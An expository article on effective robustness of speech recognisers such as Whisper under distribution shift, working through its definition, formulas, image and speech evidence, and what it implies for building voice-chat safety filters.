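# Effective robustness of speech models under distribution shift, and what it shows about their use as safety filters

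## Speech models, unfamiliar audio and the safety filter

Effective robustness is a machine-learning model's accuracy on unfamiliar data beyond what its accuracy on familiar data would predict. The idea comes from image classification. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) used it in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* to distinguish models that stay accurate on new kinds of picture from models that are more accurate in general. Researchers have since applied it to speech recognition, the automatic conversion of speech into text. Developers also turn speech recognition models into safety filters, which are classifiers that flag or block content that breaks a stated policy, such as a game's rules against bullying or racism in voice chat. Such a filter has to handle accents, microphones and slang that its developers never tested. High effective robustness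 may make a recogniser a good base for a filter, but that depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse.

### Speech recognition and word error rate

A speech recogniser turns a recording into a transcript. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper, a family of recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, does this. Software cuts the audio into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. A neural network, the encoder, turns the spectrogram into a sequence of numerical vectors. A second network, the decoder, then produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece on those vectors and the text so far. The decoder is in effect a language model that takes sound as its context, so it will fill in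 likely words as well as audible ones. People who build filters often keep the encoder and discard the decoder.

The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). It adds up the wrong words, the missing words and the inserted words and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript:

WER = (wrong + missing + inserted) / words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says "do not tell anyone where we met" and the recogniser returns "do tell anyone where we meet today". The recogniser has dropped "not", replaced "met" with "meet" and added "today". Dividing these three errors by the seven words spoken gives a WER of 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of inserted words. The largest Whisper model scored 103.4% on one Bengali test. WER also counts every error equally, although here losing "not" reverses the speaker's meaning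 and the other two errors barely change it.

WER compares strings of text, so it also penalises differences that no listener would call a mistake, such as "$68 million" for "sixty-eight million dollars". Radford and colleagues therefore standardised spelling, numbers and contractions before scoring, which cut the WER by up to half on several datasets. They warned that their rules, which they developed alongside Whisper, might suit Whisper's transcription style better than that of other models. A WER is therefore hard to interpret without its scoring rules, and figures from different papers are often not comparable.

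### Familiar and unfamiliar speech

The usual test for English is LibriSpeech. OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus* page describes about 1,000 hours of read English from LibriVox audiobooks, cut into segments and aligned with the text of the books. Each segment has one person reading finished prose aloud. The corpus has a "clean" part and a more challenging part labelled "other", each with its own test set. Researchers usually quote the score on "test-clean", which holds only 5.4 hours of speech.

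Most speech is not like that, and other collections show in how many ways it can differ:

- **Meetings.** The AMI Consortium's *AMI Corpus Overview* describes 100 hours of meetings, with microphones both close to the speakers and across the room.
- **Telephone calls.** The calls behind LDC's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Transcripts*, from the Linguistic Data Consortium, come from two older collections. In the 20 Switchboard calls, recruited speakers chat about a topic that a robot operator announces. The 20 CallHome calls are unscripted conversations between native speakers.
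- **Dinner parties.** For the *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020), groups of four friends held twenty dinner parties in real homes. Each lasted at least two hours and moved from the kitchen to the dining area to the living room, and the guests talked about whatever they liked. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) attributes the difficulty of these recordings to informal talk, fast turn-taking and the noise of cooking and eating. Even the close microphones picked up other people's voices.
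- **Regional speech.** CORAAL, a corpus from the Online Resources for African American Language project, or ORAAL, contains more than 220 interviews in regional varieties of African American Language, with speakers born between 1888 and 2005.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. For a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, held-out LibriSpeech recordings are in-distribution because the reading style and the kind of text are the same. CHiME-6 recordings of dinner parties are out-of-distribution for it in nearly every respect.

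Radford and colleagues begin with a puzzle that shows how much this matters. In 2015 the Deep Speech 2 paper reported a WER of 5.3% on LibriSpeech test-clean, against 5.8% for human transcribers, and suggested that a general-purpose system had little left to gain on clean read speech. But within about seven years the best WER had fallen to 1.4%. Yet models trained on LibriSpeech that matched or beat a human there still made roughly twice as many errors as the human on other datasets. One such model, wav2vec 2.0 Large, had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech and 65.8% on CHiME-6.

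Radford and colleagues suspect that the explanation is a difference in preparation. The human transcriber had little or no practice on LibriSpeech, so the human score measures out-of-distribution performance. The machine had trained on hundreds of hours from the same corpus, so its score measures in-distribution performance, and some of what it learned may have been quirks of that corpus that don't help elsewhere. In an earlier experiment with images, further training on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, raised a vision model's accuracy on that collection by 9.2% but brought no average gain on seven other collections showing the same objects. The evidence for speech is limited because the human baseline on the other datasets comes from one person. Radford and colleagues propose testing models zero-shot, that is, on datasets whose own training examples the model has not used.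 They tested Whisper this way after training it on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet.

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that most recognisers now beat the human baseline on clean LibriSpeech, but the error rates of several Whisper models still rise almost linearly with a dataset's statistical distance from LibriSpeech. Public rankings now draw on many sources of speech. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compare 86 systems, and their ranking for short English recordings uses the average WER across audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls, talks and parliamentary speeches. In March 2026 the best average was 5.42%, and Whisper's large-v3 model averaged 7.44%. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues also conclude from earlier comparisons that neither a single dataset nor WER alone is enough to evaluate a recogniser.

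### Two designs of speech filter

A cascade first transcribes the speech and then runs a text classifier on the transcript. An audio classifier labels the sound directly, without relying only on a transcript. In *Enhancing Multilingual Voice Toxicity Detection with Speech-Text Alignment*, Liu, Nandwana and colleagues (2024) at the gaming company Roblox compare the two mainly by how much computation they need. A cascade has to run a large recogniser that produces its transcript piece by piece, whereas an audio classifier can be a much smaller network that returns its answer in a single pass. This saves considerable computation on a platform with many simultaneous conversations.

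Accuracy is another reason to filter speech without a transcript. *Seamless* (2023), a paper on speech translation, points out that such a filter does not depend on a recogniser whose quality varies between languages, and that it may pick up harm in the tone of voice. Researchers disagree about how much harm lies in tone. Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that detecting toxic speech comes down to representing its meaning. In *Beyond Content*, Ba, Yi and colleagues (2026) assembled 32,561 English clips and labelled 6,728 of them as toxic through delivery alone, with sarcastic or sexual intonation over harmless words. A text classifier would find nothing toxic in even a perfect transcript of those clips. The proportion does not show how common such speech is in real conversation, because the dataset includes 12,816 synthetic clips, for which the researchers paired innocuous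 sentences with menacing or suggestive voices.

Direct comparisons do not settle which design is better. The audio classifier in *MuTox* (2024) performed on par with the strongest cascades and covered more than ten times as many languages. In *An Investigation Into Explainable Audio Hate Speech Detection* (2024), the cascade classified 77% of clips correctly and the audio classifier 71.43%.

In practice the designs overlap. The audio classifier of Liu and colleagues starts from the encoder of a small Whisper model and was trained on 4,080 hours of English voice chat. The training labels were produced automatically. A recogniser transcribed each recording and a text classifier labelled the transcript; people labelled only the English validation and test data. The filter needs no transcript when it runs, but a recogniser's errors can still affect it through its training labels, and it inherits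 the Whisper encoder's strengths and weaknesses. The filter in *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) also adds a classifier to Whisper's encoder, and it keeps the decoder to write the transcript. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) uses both designs in parallel. One component examines the waveform for sounds such as a child's voice or a scream, another transcribes the speech and classifies the text, and a set of rules combines the results, so that a child's voice together with sexual content can trigger a block.

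Whatever its design, a filter usually outputs a score. The toxicity detector in *ToxicTone* (2025), a study of Mandarin speech, gives each clip a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold separates toxic clips from non-toxic ones. A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Neither can be calculated from a word error rate. If 100 of 10,000 clips are harmful, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless clips, so fewer than a third of the clips it flags break the policy. A lower threshold would catch more of the harmful clips but also flag more of the harmless ones.

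### From a robust recogniser to a dependable filter

Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on transcription, translation and language identification, but not on detecting harmful speech. On unfamiliar datasets, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average than a LibriSpeech-trained model with the same LibriSpeech score. Someone who needs a safety filter may infer from this that one built from a large speech model should keep catching harmful speech in untested conditions.

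There is a good case for this reasoning, because a filter usually has to distinguish words before it can classify speech. If the recogniser in a cascade transcribes a threat as nonsense, no text classifier can recover the threat. An audio classifier does not need a transcript, but for most kinds of abuse it needs an internal representation that distinguishes between words, which a recogniser's encoder supplies. On this view, almost any speech filter requires accurate recognition under unfamiliar conditions, and a model that lacks it can be ruled out at once.

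No one can test a filter on every input, because users keep inventing slang, buying new headsets and talking over loud games. Whoever deploys a filter must extrapolate from tested conditions, and effective robustness at least measures how well a model's performance carries over to new ones. Data on harmful speech are also scarce. Liu and colleagues describe labelling toxic audio as slow and expensive, and the work exposes labellers to abuse. Transcribed speech is far more plentiful and varied. If robustness in transcription predicts robustness in filtering, developers can use existing evidence instead of collecting new recordings of abuse for every accent and room.

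To get from the measurements to the filter, the argument needs five premises:

1. **Effective robustness measures what it claims to.** A high value has to reflect an ability to cope with unfamiliar speech. It must not be a by-product of the reference test set or of the models that researchers chose for comparison.
2. **Scale raises it.** More training data or a larger model has to increase effective robustness itself, over and above any gain on familiar speech. Anyone who expects next year's bigger model to improve a filter without fresh tests relies on this premise.
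3. **Robustness in transcription carries over to detecting harm.** A model that keeps its word error rate low on new audio must also, once it is part of a filter, keep its recall high and its false-positive rate low.
4. **The shifts tested resemble those a filter meets.** Meetings, phone calls, dinner parties and interviews have to be a fair sample of the ways in which live voice chat departs from the training data, including the efforts of users who want to get past the filter.
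5. **Average scores bound the errors that matter.** A low average over many speakers and many words has to put a limit on the worst cases, such as a threat that the filter misses because of one wrong word, or a group of speakers whose harmless talk it flags again and again.

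## How effective robustness is defined and calculated

### The trouble with comparing accuracies

The model that scores higher on unfamiliar data is not necessarily the more robust one. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two image classifiers. The first correctly classifies 80% of the pictures in a standard test set and 75% of those in a test set with a distribution shift. The second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point ahead on the shifted pictures, but its accuracy dropped 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Its lead may simply reflect that it is a better classifier everywhere, which makes reference accuracy (the score on the standard test set) a confounder.

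Effective robustness is a model's accuracy under distribution shift minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same reference score. The difference can be positive or negative. Models can't be ranked by the size of their accuracy drop alone, because a model that guesses at random shows no drop under any shift.

### The formula and a worked example

Write acc₁(f) for the reference accuracy of a model f, acc₂(f) for its accuracy under shift, and β for the baseline trend, the curve that predicts the second from the first. The effective robustness of f is then

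ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

To find β for image classifiers, Taori and colleagues took 78 "standard" models, which had learned only from the usual ImageNet training set of 1,000 classes and whose developers had made no special effort at robustness. Each model is one point on a chart, with reference accuracy along the bottom and shifted accuracy up the side. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line through such points can hold only over a limited range. The points fit a line much better after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the resulting curve as

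β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and expit is its inverse, which turns the result back into an accuracy. Ordinary linear regression on the transformed scores gives the slope w and intercept b.

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. So β raises the reference odds to the power w and multiplies the result by a constant, e to the power b. Suppose that w is 1 and the constant is one half for some invented shift. The formula then predicts that the shift will halve an ordinary model's odds. A reference accuracy of 80% (odds of 4) predicts odds of 2, or an accuracy of 66.7%, and a reference accuracy of 90% (odds of 9) predicts odds of 4.5, or 81.8%.

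The first two rows below apply this baseline to the two models above. The other two rows show two hypothetical changes to the second model.

| Model | Reference accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Predicted by β | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 | |
| Second model | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 | |
| Second model after training for robustness | 80% | 72% | 66.7% | +5.3 | −4 |
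| Second model after ordinary improvement | 94% | 82% | 88.7% | −6.7 | +6 |

The first model is more robust in this sense, although the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted pictures. A model with a positive ρ can still lose accuracy under the shift. The first model loses 5 points, which is less than expected from its reference score.

The last column holds relative robustness, the companion measure that Taori and colleagues introduced for judging a change to a model. If f′ is the changed version of f, then

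τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful change needs both values to be positive. In the third row, training for robustness raises ρ from −5.8 to +5.3, but this is because the model gets worse on familiar pictures, which lowers the accuracy expected of it under shift. The new version also makes more errors on shifted pictures than the old one. In the last row, the model's accuracy under shift rises by 6 points, but an ordinary model with its new reference score would do better still, so the gain is not evidence of robustness.

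This happens with real models too. Adversarial training trains a classifier on images altered slightly to fool it. Taori and colleagues tested such classifiers on sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to a person, and scored each model on the frame it handled worst in each set. On one of the two video collections, the adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points, but their average τ, measured against the same architecture without adversarial training, was −8.5 points.

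### What 204 image models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some were natural shifts, meaning unmodified pictures from a new source, and others were synthetic shifts, such as added noise or blur. The baseline's r² is the share of the variation between models that the fitted line accounts for. It rounded to 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. It was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 on the noisiest of the video collections.

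Most proposed robustness techniques left models on or near the line. Changing the architecture raised accuracy under shift about as much as the higher reference score predicted. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and even then the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 image classes instead of 1,000 had a ρ of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had a ρ of 1.5. A large dataset alone did not guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection had a ρ of −0.23.

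A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. When Taori and colleagues cut the number of training images per class by factors of up to 32, the models' accuracy fell but their effective robustness did not change. Adding more images of the same kind or more classes moved a model along the line. The researchers caution that they could only shrink ImageNet, so larger datasets might still improve effective robustness.

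The effect of model size is similarly hard to interpret. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that changes images gradually, larger versions of one classifier lost less accuracy than smaller ones. This advantage disappeared when a partial correlation was used to remove the effect of reference accuracy from the relation between size and accuracy under shift. The larger models' higher accuracy on familiar images explained the whole advantage.

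### Why models fall on a line

The measure depends on the baseline, so its reliability depends on how regular the trend is. Older theory gives little reason to expect a trend, because it only bounds the gap between a model's accuracies on two distributions by the distance between those distributions. Two models with the same reference score could therefore differ widely under shift.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found a far tighter trend than the theory required. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, a line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a later reproduction of the collection. For 162 models that classified satellite pictures, tested on later years and scored on the region of the world where they did worst, the figure was 98.4%. Old methods such as nearest neighbours,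 which labels a picture by looking up the most similar training pictures, fell on the same CIFAR-10 line as modern neural networks. Longer training, different settings and larger random samples of the same data moved models along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Examples labelled +1 scatter around a point μ and examples labelled −1 around −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up and predicts the sign of the total. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, its accuracy is

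acc = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖))

Now the distribution shifts. The distance between the two groups changes by a factor α, the spread changes by a factor γ, and the centres move by an amount c in a random direction Δ. Substituting the new centres and the new spread gives

acc′ = Φ((α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + (c/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖)

The first term depends only on the classifier's original accuracy. The second depends on how closely its weights happen to align with the random movement. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Without it, accuracy after the shift plotted against original accuracy is a straight line with slope α/γ, provided that both axes use the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which has nearly the same shape as the logit. In a simulation by Miller and colleagues, the slope was 0.7 and d was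 100,000. At that slope, a classifier with 90% accuracy before the shift should have about 81.5% after it.

Miller and colleagues' theoretical model represents data as two round clouds of points. They do not claim that real photographs are distributed this way, but the model is useful because it makes the conditions for their argument explicit. The argument requires the classifier's weights to be unrelated to the direction of the shift. Pretraining on other data can break this condition and place the classifier above the line, because the extra data may contain information about the shift. An adversary who knows the classifiers can also break it by choosing the direction that hurts some of them most. A player who rewords a threat until a voice-chat filter lets it through does this, so the theory gives no reason to expect a stable trend for deliberate evasion.

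The linear relationship also fails, even in the simple model, if the data's spread differs between directions and the shift changes that pattern. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. The line accounted for only 44% of the variation when the noise was equally strong in all directions, but 93% when the noise matched the pattern of variation in the pictures.

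### When the trend is weak or runs backwards

Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to spot tumours, has no precise trend. The shifted test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere between 50%, which is chance, and 95% on the new one. One can still fit a curve to such points and calculate ρ, but a value of +20 or −20 may reflect little more than the random numbers with which training began.

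Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and found a trade-off. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on the new one. Reference accuracy varied little among these versions, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the downward slope clearly, along with a region where both accuracies rose together. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse correlations to some extent.

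Teney and colleagues attribute large surveys' failure to find these downward slopes to the choice of models. Surveys tend to compare different architectures after full training, and these often learn much the same thing. When the researchers kept only their own models with ten passes of training and plotted all the networks together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a rough vertical band.

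Teney and colleagues attribute this to spurious features, which are patterns that go with the right answer in the training data but mislead elsewhere. For instance, a speech filter might learn to treat the crackle of a cheap headset as a sign of abuse if most of the abuse in its training clips came through such headsets. They prove for a simple linear model that using one more spurious feature lowers the error on familiar data and, if the feature's behaviour changes enough, raises it under shift. Collecting more clips from the same source would not help, because they would have the same bias. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown how often real tasks behave like this, and the clearest slopes come from models they trained to differ from one another. But a few real cases are enough to show that nobody can assume a positive trend for a new task without checking.

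*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can also break down when the training data combines wrong labels with a spurious feature. On coloured handwritten digits, the two accuracies rose together when few labels were wrong and moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the model had fitted the wrong labels preserved the positive relationship. This finding is relevant to filters trained on machine-made labels, such as Roblox's.

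*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that spurious correlations can bend the line into a moon shape. The bend also makes a popular method for estimating accuracy under shift less reliable. The method needs no labels and relies on how often pairs of models give the same answer. With spurious correlations, models agreed more often than they were correct, so the method would overestimate their accuracy.

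Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive the conditions under which a distribution shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that under these conditions, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are no longer positively correlated across models. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show this correlation. On their reading, those benchmarks lack the shifts that would expose this reliance, and the close linear fit used as a baseline for effective robustness partly reflects an easy test.

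*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the reversal inside test sets whose overall trend is positive. Its method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a given size on which models with higher reference accuracy do worse. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images. The case closest to a safety filter is CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, where the shift is in which groups of people the comments mention. OODSelect found a reversed subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 comments.

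A search for reversals will find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation in either direction, so the reversed subsets are not just the hard cases. The reversal can also be limited to a small share of the data, as in a set of sketches where the search found it in only 6% of the pictures. The preprint says that the positive trend "is often" a product of averaging, while the conference abstract of Salaudeen and colleagues says only that it "can be". Even the weaker claim matters for a filter, because a model can score above the baseline on toxic comments as a whole while a large share of those comments follows a different trend.

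### The choice of reference set

The baseline also relies on the assumption that one test set can represent familiar data for every model in the comparison. This is reasonable when all the models were trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues study models that were not, mainly CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures with captions and can then classify a picture by choosing the description that fits it best. Earlier studies had found remarkable effective robustness in CLIP models, but they used ImageNet as the reference set, and the models had not been trained on ImageNet.

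Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of 15 million captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the reference set, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models on most of the chart, which made them look more robust. When the researchers built a reference set from YFCC pictures instead, the ranking reversed, even though the models and their scores under shift were the same.

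The reversal occurs because a model tends to score lower on a reference set that does not match its training data. A lower reference score leads the baseline to predict a lower score under shift, which is easier to beat, so the mismatch itself makes the model appear robust.

The remedy is to control for both kinds of familiar data at once. With x and y for a model's accuracies on the two reference sets, the baseline becomes

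β(x, y) = expit(wₓ · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

and effective robustness becomes

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ now stand for the two reference accuracies and acc_shift for accuracy under shift. Instead of a line through points on a chart, the regression fits a plane through points in three dimensions. To get enough spread for a good fit, Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two collections in various proportions.

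Most of the apparent gains then disappeared. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points over four shifted test sets with ImageNet as the only reference, and 0.00 with both references. For the YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The plane also predicted much better than the line. On a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, a line explained 21.6% of the variation among the ImageNet, LAION and mixed models, while the plane explained 98.2%.

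Adding a term to a regression always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, so results for other models are a better check. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models that others had trained on LAION. With the extra term, these models' average effective robustness fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though it was still 7.49 points on the renditions.

CLIP's robustness is real in one sense, since the second reference set does not change how well the models label sketches and sculptures. Someone who needs to classify sketches can still prefer them. But the second reference set removes the evidence that the models have some further quality that would protect them on shifts unlike anything in their training data. People would want that quality in a filter that must handle slang and microphones nobody has tested.

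The remedy requires knowing what data every model was trained on, and Shi and colleagues name private training data as an obstacle. The two reference sets must also resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted data. If a training set is large enough, it may already include images like those in the shifted test set.

Speech researchers have the same problem when they compare Whisper with recognisers trained on LibriSpeech and use LibriSpeech as the reference set. The reference set then matches the training data of those recognisers but not Whisper's, which, by the argument of Shi and colleagues, biases the comparison in Whisper's favour. Outsiders cannot build a second reference set to match Whisper's training data because OpenAI has not released the audio.

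### From accuracy to word error rate

The formulas above use accuracy, but speech recognition reports word error rate (WER), so 1 − WER is usually treated as the accuracy. An image classifier's accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly, so it lies between 0 and 1. 1 − WER is not a share in this sense, because WER also counts inserted words. Suppose two recognisers each get 90 words right in a 100-word passage and get the other 10 wrong. The first inserts no extra words, so its WER is 10%. The second inserts 15, so its WER is 25% and its "accuracy" is 75%, although it recognised just as many of the spoken words.

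When WER exceeds 100%, this "accuracy" is negative. Whisper's score on the Bengali test, for example, would be −3.4%. The logit of a negative number is undefined, and so is the probit, which Miller and colleagues used. An analyst can cap WER at 100%, but then a useless transcript scores the same as one full of invented words. Leaving out the affected datasets removes the worst failures from the evidence. Fitting the trend to raw error rates avoids the logarithm but gives up the scale on which the trends for images were linear. Each choice gives a different β, and therefore a different ρ, for the same transcripts.

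Because error rates on LibriSpeech are low, small differences between them can greatly change the accuracy predicted under a severe shift. A WER of 2% corresponds to odds of 49, and a WER of 3% to odds of about 32. If a shift divided every ordinary recogniser's odds by 60, the baseline would predict an accuracy of 45% for the first recogniser and 35% for the second. Shifts this severe do occur, since moving from LibriSpeech to the CHiME-6 dinner parties divides the odds of wav2vec 2.0 Large by about 69. In this example, a one-point difference in WER on LibriSpeech changes the prediction, and therefore the effective robustness, by ten points.

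Differences of that size can also come from the rules for standardising transcripts before scoring. Recognisers write numbers, contractions and hesitations differently, so a rule can reduce the error of some more than others. If it helped them all equally, the baseline would move with the models and ρ would change little. But if a rule leaves reference scores unchanged and removes five points of error under shift from one model and two from the baseline models, the first model's effective robustness rises by three points, although no model has become better at recognising words.

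## Comparisons of released speech recognisers

Most of the evidence on effective robustness in speech comes from running finished, publicly available models on the same recordings. In these comparisons, models trained on web audio have much higher effective robustness than models trained on LibriSpeech. The evidence that larger models have higher effective robustness than smaller ones is much weaker.

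### A matched pair

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper large-v2 with wav2vec 2.0 Large on datasets other than LibriSpeech. They chose wav2vec 2.0 Large because it was the LibriSpeech-trained model closest to Whisper on LibriSpeech test-clean, where both have a WER of 2.7%. It was trained first on audio without transcripts and then on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of transcribed training speech.

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0 Large | Whisper large-v2 | Reduction in errors |
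|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (sentences read by volunteers) | 29.9% | 9.0% | 69.9% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61.2% |
| CORAAL (interviews) | 35.6% | 16.2% | 54.5% |
| AMI meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% | 54.3% |
| WSJ (newspaper text read aloud) | 7.7% | 3.9% | 49.4% |
| AMI meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
| LibriSpeech "other" | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16.1% |
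| Average of all 13 shifted sets | 29.3% | 12.8% | 55.2% |

Radford and colleagues present this as a comparison of effective robustness, and it has the right form because the models have equal reference scores but different scores under shift. However, the 55.2% figure is an average of relative reductions, not a value of ρ. In that average, the drop from 7.7% to 3.9% on newspaper text counts slightly more than the drop from 67.6% to 36.4% on distant meetings. In percentage points of accuracy, the unit of ρ, the second drop is about eight times as large. The average also counts some speech twice, because the Artie corpus, which had the largest reduction (74.7%), is a subset of Common Voice.

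A matched-pair comparison also uses one model to represent the whole baseline trend, so the result depends on which model is chosen. Radford and colleagues report results for a variant of wav2vec 2.0 Large with broader pre-training, which scores 2.6% on test-clean. Against this variant, the same calculation gives Whisper large-v2 an average reduction of 43.8%. Whisper still has an advantage, but it is a fifth smaller than against the first baseline model, even though the two baseline models differ by only 0.1 points on test-clean.

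### Whisper and human transcribers

Radford and colleagues plotted each model's error on LibriSpeech against its average error on other datasets, and did the same for one human transcriber. Unlike the LibriSpeech-trained models, the zero-shot Whisper models lay along a curve that passed through the 95% confidence interval for that person. So the Whisper models lost about as much accuracy away from LibriSpeech as the person did, which fits the explanation that neither had trained for the test.

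In a second test, Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, to five professional transcription services. Four relied on people alone, and their error rates were only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance and beat Whisper by 1.15 percentage points. The test measures ordinary accuracy more than robustness because it has no reference set. The sample is also small, and people may make different errors from a model with the same error rate.

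### Eleven models as a baseline

A fitted trend needs more than one baseline model. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) used eleven recognisers trained on LibriSpeech without special measures for robustness. It took test-clean as the reference and averaged the WER over five shifted sets: Common Voice, CORAAL, CHiME-6 and the two microphone conditions of AMI. It then plotted Whisper and the paper's own OLMoASR models against this baseline. The OLMoASR models copy Whisper's architecture and have 39 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their training data come from a public list of a million hours of English web audio.

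Whisper and OLMoASR both have far lower error rates under distribution shift than LibriSpeech-trained models with similar scores on the reference test set. OLMoASR replicates the Whisper result with training data that outsiders can inspect. Across 14 test sets, its average error rate is within about one percentage point of Whisper's at every model size.

Ngo and colleagues also say that their data gives OLMoASR positive relative robustness. That measure compares a model before and after a change, but the eleven baseline models are not earlier versions of OLMoASR, and they differ from it in architecture as well as data. The comparison therefore shows that OLMoASR is better under shift but does not isolate the reason.

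The published scores are detailed enough to calculate ρ. Fitting a straight line on the logit scale to the eleven LibriSpeech-trained models gives

β(x) = expit(0.825 · logit(x) − 3.009)

Whisper large-v2 has a reference accuracy of 97.3%, which is a logit of 3.585. At that value, the line gives a predicted logit of −0.051 under shift, or an accuracy of 48.7%. The model's measured accuracy under shift is 79.2%, so its effective robustness ρ is 30.5 points.

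This line fits much more loosely than the trends for images. It accounts for only 44% of the variation among the eleven models, whereas the ImageNetV2 trend accounts for nearly all the variation among image models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models* (2025) reports that the "accuracy on the line" pattern extends to speech, but for recognising spoken commands, a narrower task than transcription.

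All seven models pre-trained on untranscribed audio (the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models) lie above the line, and the other four lie below it. Fitting the line to those seven alone accounts for 92% of their variation and reduces Whisper large-v2's ρ from 30.5 to 25.0. Whisper's advantage is large either way, but its size varies by several points depending on which models count as ordinary recognisers.

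### The Whisper family against two baselines

Whether larger models are more robust is a separate question, and the Whisper family is a natural place to look for an answer, since its members range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. The scores below come from Ngo and colleagues, and the third column is the plain average of the five shifted sets. The fourth column measures ρ against the eleven LibriSpeech-trained models. The last measures it against a trend fitted to the first six Whisper models, which leaves out large-v3 because its training data differ:

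β(x) = expit(0.851 · logit(x) − 1.716)

| Whisper model (parameters) | Reference WER | WER under shift | ρ, LibriSpeech-trained baseline | ρ, Whisper baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en (39 million) | 5.6% | 33.1% | +33.2 | +0.4 |
| base.en (74 million) | 4.2% | 29.0% | +31.5 | −1.0 |
| small.en (244 million) | 3.1% | 23.3% | +30.9 | −0.3 |
| medium.en (769 million) | 3.1% | 21.4% | +32.8 | +1.5 |
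| large-v1 (1.55 billion) | 2.7% | 21.6% | +29.7 | −0.7 |
| large-v2 (1.55 billion) | 2.7% | 20.8% | +30.5 | +0.1 |
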